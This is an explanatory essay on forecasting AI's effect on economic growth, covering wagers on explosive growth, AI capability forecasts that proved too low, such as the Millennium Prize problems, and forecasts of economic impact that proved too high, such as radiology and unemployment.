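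People who risk $60,000 to win $240,000 break even if their chance of winning is 60 ÷ 300, or 20 per cent. The bet suggests that MacAskill's side puts the chance of fast growth above 20 per cent and Moll's side puts it below. But if MacAskill's side wins, the money would arrive in a much richer economy, where an extra dollar may matter less. If each dollar won were worth half as much to them, they would need a one-in-three chance to break even. The bettors may also enjoy the publicity or want to show that they are serious. Five people's bets are weak evidence of the chance of fast growth, but they commit both sides to a definition and a date.

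### Forecasts that were too low and too high

People who expected a lot from AI have recently been more accurate about its abilities. Superforecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that another of the seven Millennium Prize problems would be solved by the end of 2026. AI helped settle two in autumn 2026, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. Terence Tao had suggested 2050 as the date for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis.

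One such miss doesn't prove much, since events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. But it should shift our trust somewhat towards a forecaster who had said 50 per cent. That forecaster gave the outcome five times the probability, so by Bayes' rule the odds that they understood AI better go up fivefold.

AI may also progress faster than the survey's slow scenario. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, where a typical project takes a professional more than a working day. This suggests that AI is close to doing half of day-long freelance software jobs, four years before the scenario's date. The comparison is rough, because the index covers many fields other than software. The scenario's household robots may take longer.

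Forecasts of AI's effects, by contrast, have often been too high. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better than them within five years. AI did become very good at reading scans, but in the Swedish breast-screening trial at least one radiologist still read every scan. In 2025, the five companies that Wachter and Wachter studied invested about 1.5 per cent of GATE's figure of $25 trillion. Ray Kurzweil and Daniel Kokotajlo also predicted the technology more accurately than its effects.

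These are well-known cases, not a random sample, and some important forecasts can't be checked yet. Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expect unemployment of 5 per cent in 2030, or 6 per cent if AI progress is rapid.

### Errors about AI and errors about growth

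People who underestimated AI's abilities haven't necessarily underestimated its effect on growth. Even if the economists in the survey are completely wrong about AI's capabilities, their forecasts for the rapid scenario put growth at only 3.3 per cent up to 2030 and 3.5 per cent in the late 2040s. Those forecasts could also be wrong, and nobody has yet seen an economy with AI that capable to check them against.

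However, some of the same reasoning may have led to both errors. Mathematicians solved one Millennium problem between 2000 and 2025, so a low forecast for 2026 looked sensible. The forecast failed because that record came from a time when people did all the work, and AI had begun to do it. Forecasts of 2 per cent growth also rest on a record from a time when people did most of the work, and that record will become a worse guide if AI takes over enough of it.

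The mathematical results are a good reason to raise estimates of the chance of very capable AI, but a weaker reason to raise growth forecasts. A proof is finished once a computer has checked it, whereas growth depends on many people buying, installing and approving the use of new technology. The forecasters who were right about AI's abilities have no comparable record of predicting that adoption.

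In Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan admits that Matthew Barnett will probably beat him in a bet about AI's abilities, but offers him a second bet, against explosive growth. Barnett already has such a bet with Ted Sanders. Barnett wins if, before 2043, world output or world energy use rises more than 30 per cent above its previous peak in a single year. The energy test is useful because it doesn't depend on how statisticians value goods that didn't exist the year before.
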